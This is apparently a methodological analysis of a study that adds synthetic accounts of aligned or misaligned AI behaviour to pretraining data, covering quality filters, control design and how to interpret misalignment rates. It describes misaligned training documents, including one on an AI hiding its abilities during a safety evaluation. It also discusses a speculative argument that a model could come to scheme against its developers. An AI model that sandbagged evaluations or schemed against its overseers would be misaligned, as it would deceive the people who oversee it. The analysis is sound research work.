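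Misaligned documents had a much smaller effect when the model trained on them throughout. They raised the article rate by 6.1 points and left the textbook rate unchanged. During midtraining, the same model's misalignment rate fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps, about 8.4 billion tokens, although the proportion of misaligned documents was the same as before. The team found no obvious error in the setup that would explain the drop. The 50.8% rate at the end of midtraining may therefore understate the effect of pretraining on misaligned documents.

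Documents inserted late had stronger effects on the base models, even though their 500 million tokens were less than 0.1% of all training tokens, compared with about 1% in the main experiment. Adding misaligned documents after midtraining brought the rate to 73.5%. Late insertion may have had a stronger effect partly because the documents were concentrated, making up half of the last billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, may also have contributed, because it fell to zero at the end of midtraining and then restarted at its midtraining peak. The control did not get an extra billion tokens, but a difference of that size is unlikely to explain a change of 29 points in one direction and 44 in the other.

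### What "Unfiltered" limits

Tice and colleagues describe the "Unfiltered" corpus as having natural levels of discourse about AI, and suggest, based on the 14-point gap, that internet-scale training data may be making models less aligned. But the control's text had already passed DCLM's quality filter, so the gap measures only the effect of the writing about AI that survived it.

The flagged share of 9.30% also applies only to DCLM and can't be used as an estimate for the web. If DCLM's classifier kept flagged documents at twice its average rate, they would have made up about 4.7% of the pool it scored, or 18.6% if it kept them at half the average rate. DCLM's preference for stories and forum threads suggests that flagged documents are overrepresented, but the classifier's reliance on assistant-like wording could raise or lower their share. Applying the same topic filter to the pool before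 quality filtering might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

The gap also doesn't show how recent writing about real assistants affects a model, since DCLM's crawls end in 2022. Removing that writing from a newer corpus could lower the misalignment rate, or raise it if much of it shows assistants being helpful.

The comparisons of added documents depend less on the label. The "Unfiltered" model and the models with added documents share the same DCLM text, so the 35.5-point fall is a fair estimate of the effect of adding the aligned documents to that text. Only the claim about the web's own influence needs a less selected control.

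### After post-training

The team then gave every model the same post-training, based on that of the open model OLMo 3. This consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations and preference training on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers, without the reinforcement learning that companies commonly add. The next table gives misalignment rates on article questions under three system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

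| Baseline corpus and added documents | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfiltered" | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| "Unfiltered", aligned throughout | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| "Unfiltered", aligned in midtraining | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| "Unfiltered", aligned after midtraining | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
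| Filtered, aligned throughout | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Filtered, aligned in midtraining | 20.4% | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| Filtered, aligned after midtraining | 11.9% | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| "Unfiltered", misaligned throughout | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| "Unfiltered", misaligned in midtraining | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| "Unfiltered", misaligned after midtraining | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

With no system prompt, the gap between "Unfiltered" and Filtered shrinks to 4.1 points. With the prompt that calls the model an AI assistant, it is 9.6 points on the article questions and 13.1 on the textbook questions. The prompt raises the "Unfiltered" model's rate by about six points and leaves the Filtered model's almost unchanged. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts this, because the words "AI assistant" should bring up whatever the model learned to associate with AI from its corpus. But the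 evidence for the hypothesis is modest, because there is only one model of each kind.

Post-training changed the control, "Unfiltered", surprisingly little. The prompt for base models also states that the model is an AI, so the fairest comparison is with the "AI assistant" column, where the control's rate fell from 44.7% to 41.0%. All six models trained on aligned documents got worse on the same comparison, by 3 to 15 points. The rate for the "Unfiltered" model that received those documents after midtraining rose from 0.9% to 14.4%. The team's explanation is that the safety examples in post-training concern toxic content, dangerous requests and copyright, whereas the test concerns deception, power-seeking and shutdown.

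Two public models of about the same size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, scored 17.3% and 15.2% without a system prompt. These rates are below the control's 34.9% and close to the 13.2% of the model with aligned documents throughout. The OLMo models had different pretraining mixtures and fuller post-training, so it isn't clear why they did better than the control. But a model of this size can evidently reach such a rate without relying on aligned documents, and the same documents might help less with a stronger baseline.

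The model trained with misaligned documents throughout ended up below the control, at 26.9%. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Adding misaligned documents late left the rate about ten points above the control's.

Aligned documents did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. All four main models developed emergent misalignment when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. No pretraining condition was consistently better than the others. The fine-tuned models also scored much higher on the two-option questions, which is some evidence that the questions detect a disposition that also appears in other settings.

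### How the baseline changed between versions

In the December version, the team had added its two sets of documents to different corpora. The aligned documents went into the topic-filtered corpus and the misaligned ones into the "Unfiltered" corpus, both in midtraining only and at less than a tenth of the later dose. Write B for the DCLM text, F for its topic-filtered version and D for the aligned documents. Comparing the aligned model with the control then combines two changes:

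m(F + D) − m(B) = [m(F + D) − m(F)] + [m(F) − m(B)].

With the revised base-model rates for documents added throughout training, the documents account for 26.7 points of the 40.5-point fall and the topic filter for 13.8. The December version included a Filtered model without documents, so readers could separate the two effects. But it had no model trained on the Unfiltered corpus with aligned documents. Such a model would show whether the documents still work when the corpus also contains the web's accounts of AI behaving badly, which matters to any developer unwilling to delete a tenth of its training text.

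The revision adds this comparison, which commenters had requested. On the "Unfiltered" corpus, the aligned documents lowered the article rate by 35.5 points, so they worked without the topic filter. On the filtered corpus, they lowered it by 26.7 points from a lower start, so which effect is larger depends on the scale used to compare them. With the aligned documents included, topic filtering added little. It lowered the article rate from 9.2% to 4.2% when the documents were present throughout, and raised it from 0.9% to 2.8% when they were added after midtraining. After post-training, neither corpus did consistently better. The team concluded that adding good examples works better than deleting bad ones, which holds for this test and corpus.

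The revision also reversed two December results. After post-training, without a system prompt, the December model with misaligned documents scored 60%, against 46% for the control. In the revision, the main model with misaligned documents scores below its control. The reversal seems to come from when the models received the documents. The revised model closest to December's received them only in midtraining, and it still scores 9.7 points above the control.

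The control's rate under those conditions fell from 46% to 34.9% between versions. No documents had been added to that model's training data, so something else in the training or testing must also have changed. This 11-point drop is larger than the post-training difference between "Unfiltered" and Filtered under any of the three prompts, so rates from the two versions should not be mixed.

The other reversal concerns harmless fine-tuning, which is further training on material unrelated to safety. In December, the team continued training its finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. The "Unfiltered" model and the one with misaligned documents returned to roughly their rates from before post-training, while the Filtered and aligned models kept their low rates or improved. The team took this as evidence that post-training only suppresses a disposition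 acquired earlier. In the revision, it used about 728 million tokens of the same kinds of material, roughly six times as much, and the models generally kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. The revised study therefore no longer supports the claim that pretraining dispositions return by themselves.

### Single runs and closely matched questions

The team trained each model once, so the standard errors, mostly between one and two points, reflect only variation between prompts. The capability scores give some idea of the noise between training runs. When aligned documents were added throughout training, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 0.66 to 0.55 on the Unfiltered corpus but went from 0.65 to 0.66 on the Filtered one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger loss was on the Filtered corpus. The added documents were the same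 in each case, so much of the difference is probably due to chance or the order of the training data.

The team also suggests that the choice of baseline may explain some of the losses. DCLM's developers tuned it for PIQA, GSM8K and two of the other capability tests, so almost any untuned addition could move the mixture away from its best point. If so, part of the apparent loss from adding alignment documents comes from disturbing a corpus optimised for the same benchmarks, and a less carefully tuned baseline might show a smaller loss.

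A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of how it would act. The scenarios last a single turn, and one option is recognisably the good one, so a model could do well by picking the answer that sounds responsible. The team accepts that realistic tests would need tools and long tasks, which models of this size cannot handle.

A more serious concern is that the documents resemble the questions. Both describe an AI choosing between two courses of action on a theme from the AI safety literature. The textbook questions are new to the model, but the same generator wrote them in the same format and on many of the same themes, so success on them shows only that the training transfers to very similar material. The team also tried stories about virtuous machines in other settings, which had much less effect, and it acknowledges that resemblance to the test may be the main reason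 its scenario-based documents did better. The 36-point fall may therefore overstate how much a developer would gain by training on accounts of good AI behaviour written without knowledge of the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses wider transfer.

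## Whether added documents should pass the baseline's filter

Tice and colleagues describe how they generated the documents they added to DCLM but mention no quality filter, and DCLM's classifier might have rejected many of them. A critic could therefore attribute part of the documents' effect to the kind of text they are rather than to what the AI does in them.

Experimenters can handle added documents in three ways. They can run the documents through the baseline's filter and train only on those that pass. They can exempt the documents from the filter, because the documents are the treatment and filtering would alter it. Or they can exempt them and also give the control an equal amount of neutral text from the same generator, so that both models train on the same amount of unfiltered machine-generated text.

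### What filtering does to the treatment

The argument for filtering is that if one rule selects all the text, a difference between the two models can't come from a kind of page that the baseline leaves out. Filtering also imitates what would happen if someone published the documents on the web and a developer's crawler collected them.

The trouble is that quality filters treat genres very differently. Suppose an experimenter has 5 billion tokens of added documents, half expository (articles, lecture notes, textbook chapters) and half fiction, and the filter keeps 60% of the expository half and 10% of the fiction. What remains is

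2.5 × 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 billion tokens.

The filter has cut the dose by 65%, to 1.75 billion tokens, and raised the expository share from 50% to 86%. If the model then scores the same as its control, the dose may have been too small, the stories may have been the part that worked and only a tenth of them survived, or accounts of good behaviour may have no effect on this model. The result can't distinguish between these explanations.

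The pass rates in this example are invented, but they resemble those of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which kept 54% of academic writing and 10% of creative writing in the comparison by Wettig and colleagues. DCLM's classifier kept 27% and 43%, respectively. At DCLM's rates, the same 5 billion tokens would again shrink to 1.75 billion, but 61% of the remaining tokens would be fiction instead of 14%. Two laboratories that each filtered the same documents with their own baseline's classifier would therefore test different treatments. If their results disagreed, neither could confidently attribute the difference to the baseline.

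The two classifiers differ in which websites they rate highly, as well as which genres. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that each rated highly in one 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. Only 368 web domains were in the top 1,000 for both classifiers.

An experimenter could restore the dose by generating more text. In the example, getting 2.5 billion tokens of each genre past the filter would take about 4.2 billion tokens of exposition and 25 billion of fiction. At roughly $500 per billion tokens, the rate Tice and colleagues paid to generate theirs with small commercial models, this would cost about $15,000, less than half the cost of training one of their models. But the surviving fiction would still be unrepresentative, since a filter like FineWeb-Edu's would keep only the tenth of the stories that most resembled a school lesson.

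### How quality filters score machine-written text

How much a filter would discard depends on how it scores machine-written text, and the evidence suggests that it scores such text rather well. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities, reports the scores FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave to 100 English documents from each of six corpora. The researchers' own corpus, SYNTH, which is entirely machine-written and draws mostly on Wikipedia articles, averaged 2.23 on the scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.64 for a corpus of Wikipedia pages and 1.21 for FineWeb.

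Even so, SYNTH's score of 2.23 is below the 2.5 that a page needs to enter FineWeb-Edu, so a typical SYNTH document would probably fail. The sample is small, though the 95% intervals for SYNTH (2.10 to 2.35) and FineWeb (1.09 to 1.33) are far apart. The larger problem is that SYNTH documents consist of a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, so they are not much like a news story or a film synopsis about an AI.

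Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closer to isolating the effect of machine style by keeping the content fixed. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. Scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose more, by about 0.4 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of machine writing from that of encyclopedic layout, since every rewritten page had both. Part of the problem seems to lie in the grades the classifier was trained on. Human annotators graded 100 documents chosen from those whose scores changed most, and their grades were on average 0.77 points lower than those a Llama model gave with the same instructions.

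Quality classifiers can also pass deliberately worthless text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the output of tools that feed generated pages to AI crawlers to trap them or spoil the training data. Learned quality classifiers failed to separate this material from genuine text and scored some of it higher. A simple formatting rule did better against one tool, whose pages contain only titles, metadata and links. The rule accepted 36.3% of that tool's output and 98.3% of real web text. A document that passes a learned classifier therefore has the style the classifier favors, but it may still be nonsense.

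A more specific reason to expect high scores from DCLM's classifier is that many of its positive examples are model-generated conversations. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 standard benchmark items in a large web corpus and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier consistently ranked the benchmark items especially high.

Experiments on dispositions test models with a set of questions and answers. If DCLM's classifier prefers documents laid out like a test, filtering the added documents would favour those closest in form to the evaluation. The main doubt about the scenario documents is already that they resemble the test, and filtering could strengthen that resemblance.

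Some filters go further and use machine-written text as the standard for good writing. *GneissWeb* trained one of its classifiers on 200,000 good examples, 190,000 of them machine-written textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. Such a filter would probably rate machine-written stories more favorably than FineWeb-Edu's would.

Nobody seems to have published scores for the documents that Tice and colleagues added, although the documents and both classifiers are public. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100 hours to score FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, scoring all 11 billion tokens of aligned and misaligned documents would take between four and five H100 hours.

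### What researchers do with their own documents

There seems to be no agreed practice. Tice and colleagues describe their generating models, prompts and formats at length but don't mention a quality filter. Work on capabilities often leaves machine-generated text unfiltered because filtering comes before generation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that earlier projects rewrote web pages in Wikipedia style after filtering, so the classifier was applied only to the original pages. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates pretraining data in Indian languages, did check its output, using a classifier its developers trained to label the generated text as high or low quality rather than a filter from an existing web corpus.

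A purpose-built check makes more sense for dispositions too. It could test whether the AI in each document takes the action it is supposed to take, and whether the text presents that action approvingly. One of the misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues reproduce is a textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities during a safety evaluation. The chapter presents the deception as a cautionary case study, with a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement and a promise to discuss safeguards. A model could learn from this that AI systems deceive their evaluators, or that deceiving evaluators is a known problem that responsible people guard against. If many of the misaligned documents hedge in this way, that may be one reason why they moved the misalignment rate so little when the model trained on them throughout. A quality filter would not catch the problem, because it favors careful,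 balanced text like this chapter.

### Why the stories did worse

A filter's removal of fiction matters only if fiction works, and Tice and colleagues have some evidence that their fiction did not. They tested two sets of stories in midtraining, on the topic-filtered version of DCLM. The first set was 5,219 works of public-domain fiction, about 881 million tokens, rewritten to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The second was 28,872 new stories, about 346 million tokens, set in many places and periods. Each has a virtuous character who is named with a reserved token and follows a list of principles for how a good AI should behave. Models trained on either set did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the scenario documents.

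When the prompt told the model that it was the character in the stories, models trained on the second set did have a lower misalignment rate than the "Unfiltered" control. The team takes this as some evidence that a model can acquire dispositions for personas other than "AI assistant". However, the comparison favors the stories, because these models had also trained on topic-filtered text, which on its own lowered the rate by about 14 points under the ordinary prompt.

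The rewritten classics had 881 million tokens against about 500 million for the scenario documents, so a smaller dose can't explain their result. Density is a better candidate. The scenario documents average about 740 tokens and each covers a single decision, so 500 million tokens contain roughly 680,000 decisions with reasons. The rewritten classics average about 169,000 tokens, so each book would need 130 clear decisions by its AI, or one every 1,300 tokens, to match that number. The team similarly notes that stories spend much of their length on plot and scenery, and adds that the AI is often not the main character.

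The stories are also further from the test. The scenario documents came from the test's own questions, whereas stories about a loyal companion on a raft rarely involve deciding whether to copy an AI's weights to an outside server. The team's personality tests offer some support for this explanation. On 8,000 multiple-choice questions about personality, the scenario documents hardly changed the base model's scores for traits such as openness and extraversion, though they lowered its scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The documents seem to have the most effect on subjects close to their own.

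Genre is the least tested explanation. The scenario documents also included science fiction passages and film synopses, and the team gives no separate results for them. The experiment therefore compared a mixed collection of short, dense, on-topic documents with long, diffuse, off-topic stories. An experimenter could test genre alone by writing each scenario once as an article and once as a short story of the same length. Until someone does this, the poor results of the two story sets aren't a good reason to let a filter remove fiction.

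A filter would also score these long stories on very little of their text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads 512 tokens at a time, so *It's All Training* averaged its scores over several passages per document. If the classifier were applied only once to each document, the filter would keep or reject an average rewritten classic based on 0.3% of the text, probably from before the AI companion appears.

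### Neutral text for the control

Exempting the documents avoids all this, but it leaves open how much of their effect comes from what the AI does in them. Some of it might come from the generator's style, or simply from reading more about AI. A control that trains on neutral text N from the same generator deals with this. The effect of the documents D is then

Δ = m(B + D) − m(B + N),

where m is the misalignment rate and B the baseline corpus, as before.

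Tice and colleagues already used part of this design. Their aligned and misaligned sets differ mainly in which action the AI takes, yet the models trained on them throughout ended 41.6 points apart on the article questions (9.2% and 50.8%). Both sets share the same machine style, so it can hardly explain the gap.

Style could still affect the right reference point for measuring the two effects. Measured from the control's rate of 44.7%, the aligned documents had nearly six times the effect of the misaligned ones. Suppose, for illustration, that neutral documents about AI would have lowered the rate to 35%, because practice with such scenarios helps a small model recognise the responsible option. The aligned documents would then account for a fall of 25.8 points and the misaligned ones for a rise of 15.8. The effects would be much closer in size, which would weaken the claim that good examples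 are far more powerful than bad ones.

The choice of neutral text depends on which effects the control is meant to remove, and the experimenter has to specify them. Documents on an unrelated subject, like those Baines and colleagues used for their control, control for the extra training and, if the same generator writes them, for its style. Documents about AI in which nobody faces a moral choice also control for the effect of training on text about AI, which some experimenters would count as part of the treatment. Documents that describe the test's scenarios but stop before the decision are the closest match, although the model may fill in the decision from its other training data.

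The other objection is cost, since training a neutral control from scratch takes another run, at about $35,000. But if the documents are added after midtraining, the neutral version can start from the same finished base model and needs only an extra billion tokens of training, followed by post-training.

### Whether a model can tell that documents are fabricated

A model may learn more from text that looks reliable, in which case position-by-position comparisons of filters are wrong to treat a document's style as a side issue. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found evidence that language models can pick up signs of a document's quality during training and then absorb its content differently. The idea is that if statements with certain features have helped the model predict other text, later statements with those features influence it more. Polished, encyclopedic documents might then shape a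 disposition more than rambling ones with the same message, and the documents a quality filter kept would have more influence on average.

In June 2026, a LessWrong post called *Alignment pretraining could backfire* used the same finding to argue against adding machine-written documents at all. Its author labels the argument speculative. Nothing else in the corpus refers to these documents, and language models are good at guessing where a text came from, so a capable model should be able to recognise them as fabricated. It may also notice what its developers have removed. The model's personality then has to fit these observations, and fiction offers a character who fits them, the child who rebels after finding out that its parents taught it a false picture of the world. A model that adopted this role would distrust its developers and might scheme against them.

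One commenter replied that there was no empirical evidence for this, and that a model with no particular starting character seems more likely to resent its later training than one that starts with a good character. The commenter also suggested telling the model that the documents are synthetic. On reliability, the commenter cited a newer study by Slocum and colleagues (2025), in which the apparent source of machine-written documents had little or no effect on how well they implanted a belief. The post's author liked the idea of telling the model, but pointed out that the same study found implanted beliefs brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Slocum and colleagues also used only about 20 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion.

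Another commenter questioned whether fabricated documents would make a model resentful. The model would need to understand its own situation during pretraining or recall the documents in detail later, and by then it would have seen many other synthetic texts and have no reason to single these out. It would also have no natural corpus to compare them with, because availability, quality and computing budgets shape every training set, including DCLM. The author replied that models may care about the difference between material that teaches a skill and material that purports to describe the world. That distinction has some merit, since a generator invents text, whereas a filter only selects from what people wrote.

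Filtering the added documents may do little to stop a model from recognising them as fabricated. A classifier that reads one page at a time can't check whether anything else in the corpus mentions the page, so a fabricated document can pass easily and remain just as detectable. The baseline's age may matter more. DCLM's crawls end in 2022, so its web pages contain little modern machine-generated prose, and the added documents may be unusually easy to recognise there. Adding neutral generated text only to the control doesn't help, because the model trained on the aligned documents never sees it. An experimenter worried about detection would have to give the neutral text to both models, so that the generator's style no longer signals that a document is about a well-behaved AI.

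### The cost in capability

Adding documents that the corpus wasn't tuned for can also make a model slightly worse at other tasks. The table shows the average score that Tice and colleagues reported on seven capability tests after post-training.

| Added documents | Baseline corpus | None added | Throughout | Midtraining only | After midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | "Unfiltered" | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
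| Aligned | Filtered | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Misaligned | "Unfiltered" | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The largest fall, from 0.49 to 0.45, occurred when aligned documents were added throughout training on the "Unfiltered" corpus. This fits the team's suggestion that untuned text disturbs DCLM's mixture, since the model lost about 7 points on average on the four tests DCLM's developers tuned the mixture for, and about 1 point on the other three.

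The pattern is much weaker on the Filtered corpus, where the same documents lowered scores by about 2 points on the four tuned tests, so chance may account for part of the pattern. The loss can't come from missing DCLM text, because the team added its documents to the 500 billion tokens without replacing any. The loss also doesn't seem to depend on how the AI behaves in the documents, since the misaligned set lowered scores about as much as the aligned set.

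Filtering the added documents might reduce the capability loss if their style is causing it, but nobody appears to have tried this. The neutral control would be more informative. If neutral text from the same generator also lowered capability scores by four points, the loss would come from the generator's prose or the changed order of the training data, not from the accounts of good behaviour.

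## Floor, ceiling and chance effects in measured dispositions

Scores on Tice and colleagues' misalignment test can range from 0% (the floor) to 100% (the ceiling). A floor effect occurs when a model already scores so low that the test can't register further improvement, and a ceiling effect occurs when it scores so high that the test can't register further worsening. The control scored 44.7% on article questions, so aligned documents could lower the rate by at most 44.7 points and misaligned documents could raise it by at most 55.3.

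The usable floor is slightly above zero because a few of the answer keys are debatable. The lowest article score of any model in the study was 0.9%, or about 24 of the 2,671 questions. A score that low may reflect the answer key as much as the model.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI counterfactuals make distant policy risks feel closer, describes the same problem in surveys. A person who marks 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 may hold exactly that view or a stronger one that the scale can't express, and ordinary regression can't distinguish the two. The study therefore also used a Tobit model, which assumes an unobserved response y* behind each recorded answer y, with

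y = min(U, max(L, y*)),

where L and U are the ends of the scale. The model estimates the effect on y* instead of y. In Study 1, this gave no evidence that a ceiling had suppressed the effects. In Study 2, the intervention raised the share of participants at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 points on each of seven attitude questions, and the Tobit estimates exceeded the ordinary ones. The ordinary estimates had therefore probably missed part of the effect.

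If a two-option test records only which option a model picks, a model that gives the aligned option a probability of 55% gets the same credit as one that gives it 99.9%. Training could raise that probability from 55% to 99.9% on hundreds of questions without changing the model's score.

### Nothing left to remove, or no room to register it

Removing documents from a corpus can leave the misalignment rate unchanged even if such documents affect it. The corpus may have contained so few of them that the filtered and unfiltered versions are nearly the same text, or the control may already score so close to the floor that the test can't detect an improvement.

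The experimenter can check whether a corpus contains any text on the topic before training, by counting what the topic filter removes, but can only tell from the control's score whether the test leaves room for improvement. Harder questions would give a high-scoring control room to improve, but no change to the questions would help if the corpus had no text on the topic to remove.

Neither problem affected the main removal experiment by Tice and colleagues. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, and the control's rate of 44.7% left plenty of room below it. Larger models may leave less. When OpenAI put the same questions to models about the size of its o4-mini, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all the models were much better aligned. The gaps could be smaller partly because there was less room for the rates to differ.

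### One comparison on several scales

Headroom also complicates comparisons between baselines. On article questions, including aligned documents throughout training lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 points on the "Unfiltered" baseline (44.7% to 9.2%) and by 26.7 points on the topic-filtered one (30.9% to 4.2%). The filtered control could fall by at most 30.9 points, so even documents that eliminated misalignment would have produced a smaller drop there. The difference in drops therefore doesn't show that topic filtering weakens the documents' effect.

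Statisticians often compare probabilities by their log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50% and falls without limit as p approaches zero. On this scale, a fall from 4% to 2% is about as large as a fall from 50% to 33%. The "Unfiltered" model moved from −0.21 to −2.29, a change of −2.08, and the filtered model moved from −0.80 to −3.13, a change of −2.32. The documents' effect now appears larger on the filtered baseline, where they divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about 10, compared with 8 on the "Unfiltered" one.

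On the textbook questions, the effect is larger on the "Unfiltered" baseline in both percentage points and log-odds, so this reversal does not appear. The documents lowered the rate from 39.6% to 5.9% on the "Unfiltered" baseline (a log-odds change of −2.35) and from 21.7% to 4.0% on the filtered one (−1.89).

A third scale divides the fall by the headroom. Anthropic uses such a measure in a study of AI agents that do alignment research. The measure, called "safety headroom closed", is the fraction of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that a method closes. The table applies all three scales to the published base-model rates. In each cell, the first figure is for the "Unfiltered" baseline and the second for the filtered one.

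| Aligned documents added | Questions | Fall in points | Headroom closed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Article | 35.5 / 26.7 | 79% / 86% | −2.08 / −2.32 |
| Throughout | Textbook | 33.7 / 17.7 | 85% / 82% | −2.35 / −1.89 |
| Midtraining only | Article | 38.7 / 28.6 | 87% / 93% | −2.54 / −2.94 |
| Midtraining only | Textbook | 35.3 / 20.9 | 89% / 96% | −2.68 / −3.54 |
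| After midtraining | Article | 43.8 / 28.1 | 98% / 91% | −4.49 / −2.74 |
| After midtraining | Textbook | 39.0 / 20.2 | 98% / 93% | −4.69 / −2.90 |

Measured in points, the documents always had a larger effect on the "Unfiltered" baseline, which was almost inevitable given its extra headroom. The other two scales agree with each other in every row, but they show a larger effect on the filtered baseline in three rows and on the "Unfiltered" baseline in the other three. The table therefore does not support a general claim that topic filtering strengthens or weakens the effect of aligned documents.

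Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which two variables affect the logarithm of an outcome independently. A regression on the logarithm shows no significant interaction, but a regression on the raw outcome does. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds.

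The choice of scale should depend on the experimenter's question. The fall in percentage points shows how many bad choices the documents prevent. Log-odds are better for testing whether the documents' effect is equally strong from two different starting rates, but this assumes that equally strong effects produce equal changes in log-odds. A developer deciding which model to release can look only at the final rates, 9.2% and 4.2%.

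Log-odds are also sensitive to small errors near the floor. The published standard error on the 4.2% rate is about one point, and moving that rate by one point changes its log-odds by about 0.25, roughly the whole difference between −2.08 and −2.32 (0.24). The reversal on the article questions could therefore disappear with slightly different prompt wording. Variation between training runs, which the standard errors leave out, adds further uncertainty.

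### When the order of the baselines changes

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the two effects additive. No transformation can do this if one of the effects changes direction. For example, if a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no rescaling of the outcome will make it equally good for both.

The same rule applies to the topic filter. Filtering lowers the article rate both without added documents and with aligned documents throughout training, so some stretched or compressed scale would make the two reductions equal. The difference between 35.5 and 26.7 points is therefore removable and, by itself, weak evidence that the baseline changes how the documents work.

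When the team added documents after midtraining, filtering instead raised the article rate from 0.9% to 2.8% and the textbook rate from 0.6% to 1.5%. Filtering had helped when there were no added documents, and a change of scale cannot remove this reversal. If the result is real, the writing about AI that remained in the "Unfiltered" corpus made the added documents more effective.

This may be because a model needs some idea of how AI systems misbehave before examples of good behaviour can teach it much. Tice and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that their filtered model had little or no exposure to AI in high-stakes settings and probably did not know the considerations involved.

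On the article questions, the reversal amounts to about 50 questions close to the floor, from one model of each kind. It also disappears after post-training when there is no system prompt, and the filtered model again has the lower rate. A difference between 0.9% and 2.8% is too small to support strong conclusions about either corpus without more training runs.

### The chance level

The chance level of 50% is in the middle of the scale. A rate can move towards it because the model's disposition has changed or because the model can no longer follow the questions and is guessing.

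A simple model separates these possibilities. Suppose the test-taker understands a share c of the questions, picks the misaligned option on a share q of those, and guesses on the rest. Its misalignment rate is then

m = c × q + (1 − c) × ½.

The control's 44.7% rate of bad choices fits many combinations of comprehension and disposition. The model could understand every question and choose badly on 44.7% of them. It could understand half, choose badly on 39.4% of those, and guess on the rest with a 50% chance of choosing badly. It could also understand only 10.6%, always choose well on those, and guess on the rest. The overall rate can't distinguish these very different dispositions.

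The main result for misaligned documents is that adding them throughout training raised the article rate from 44.7% to 50.8%, but this is hard to interpret. A model unable to follow any of the questions would score 50% by chance, so confusion alone could account for 5.3 of the 6.1 points. The rise could also be a real but modest change in disposition. The textbook rate barely moved.

One capability score is consistent with the first explanation. After post-training, the model with misaligned documents throughout scored 0.54 on PIQA, compared with 0.66 for the control. PIQA also has two options, so 0.54 is close to guessing. But the "Unfiltered" model with aligned documents throughout scored 0.55 on PIQA and still picked the aligned action on more than 90% of article questions as a base model, so weak physical reasoning doesn't prevent a model of this size from following the scenarios.

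Chance can't explain the larger effects, because guessing would not take a model far past 50%. The article rate reached 67.2% when misaligned documents were added only in midtraining, and 73.5% when they were added after it. Under the simple model above, the two trained models must have understood at least 34% and 47% of the questions, even if they chose the misaligned option on every question they understood. The corresponding textbook rates are also well above 50%. The scale therefore had room to show a large effect from misaligned documents, so the small rise from documents throughout training can't be due to a ceiling.

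These minimum shares depend on guesses splitting evenly. A model that doesn't understand a scenario may still prefer the option that mentions transparency or developers' approval, and would score below 50% without understanding the question. Scores below 50% are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than scores above 50%.

A strong preference for one position pulls the measured rate towards 50%, as guessing does, because the team averages over both orders of the options. On most prompts, the base models picked a given position 40–60% of the time, but the control had the strongest preference. Its true tendency towards the aligned action may therefore be somewhat stronger than its 44.7% rate suggests.

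Guessing also shrinks differences between models. If two models both understand a share c of the questions, the gap between their measured rates is c times the gap on the questions they understand. At c = 0.5, a real difference of 20 points is measured as 10. A baseline that produces a less capable model can therefore make the same documents appear to have a smaller effect, even when scores are far from the floor and ceiling.

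One way to check whether a model scoring near 50% is guessing is to change its instructions. After post-training, Meta's Llama-2 7B scored 44.1% on the article questions without a system prompt, close to the control's rate before post-training. With a prompt describing it as helpful, honest and harmless, it scored 18.8%, so it could evidently tell many of the options apart, and its first score was not mainly due to confusion. The post-trained control's score changed much less, from 34.9% to 33.5%, so this check doesn't show whether the control was guessing.

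A more direct check is to tell the model to choose the way a misaligned AI would, as the team did with GPT-5.2. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a rate near 50% under that instruction would suggest that it either doesn't understand the questions or can't follow the instruction.

The control's rate before post-training was 41% in the December draft by Tice and colleagues and 44.7% in the revision. This 3.7-point difference is more than half the 6.1-point rise from misaligned documents.

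### The personality tests

The clearest sign that a model moved towards chance comes from TRAIT, the personality questions that Tice and colleagues gave their base models. Each question has four options, two showing a high level of a trait and two a low level, so random answers again score about 50%.

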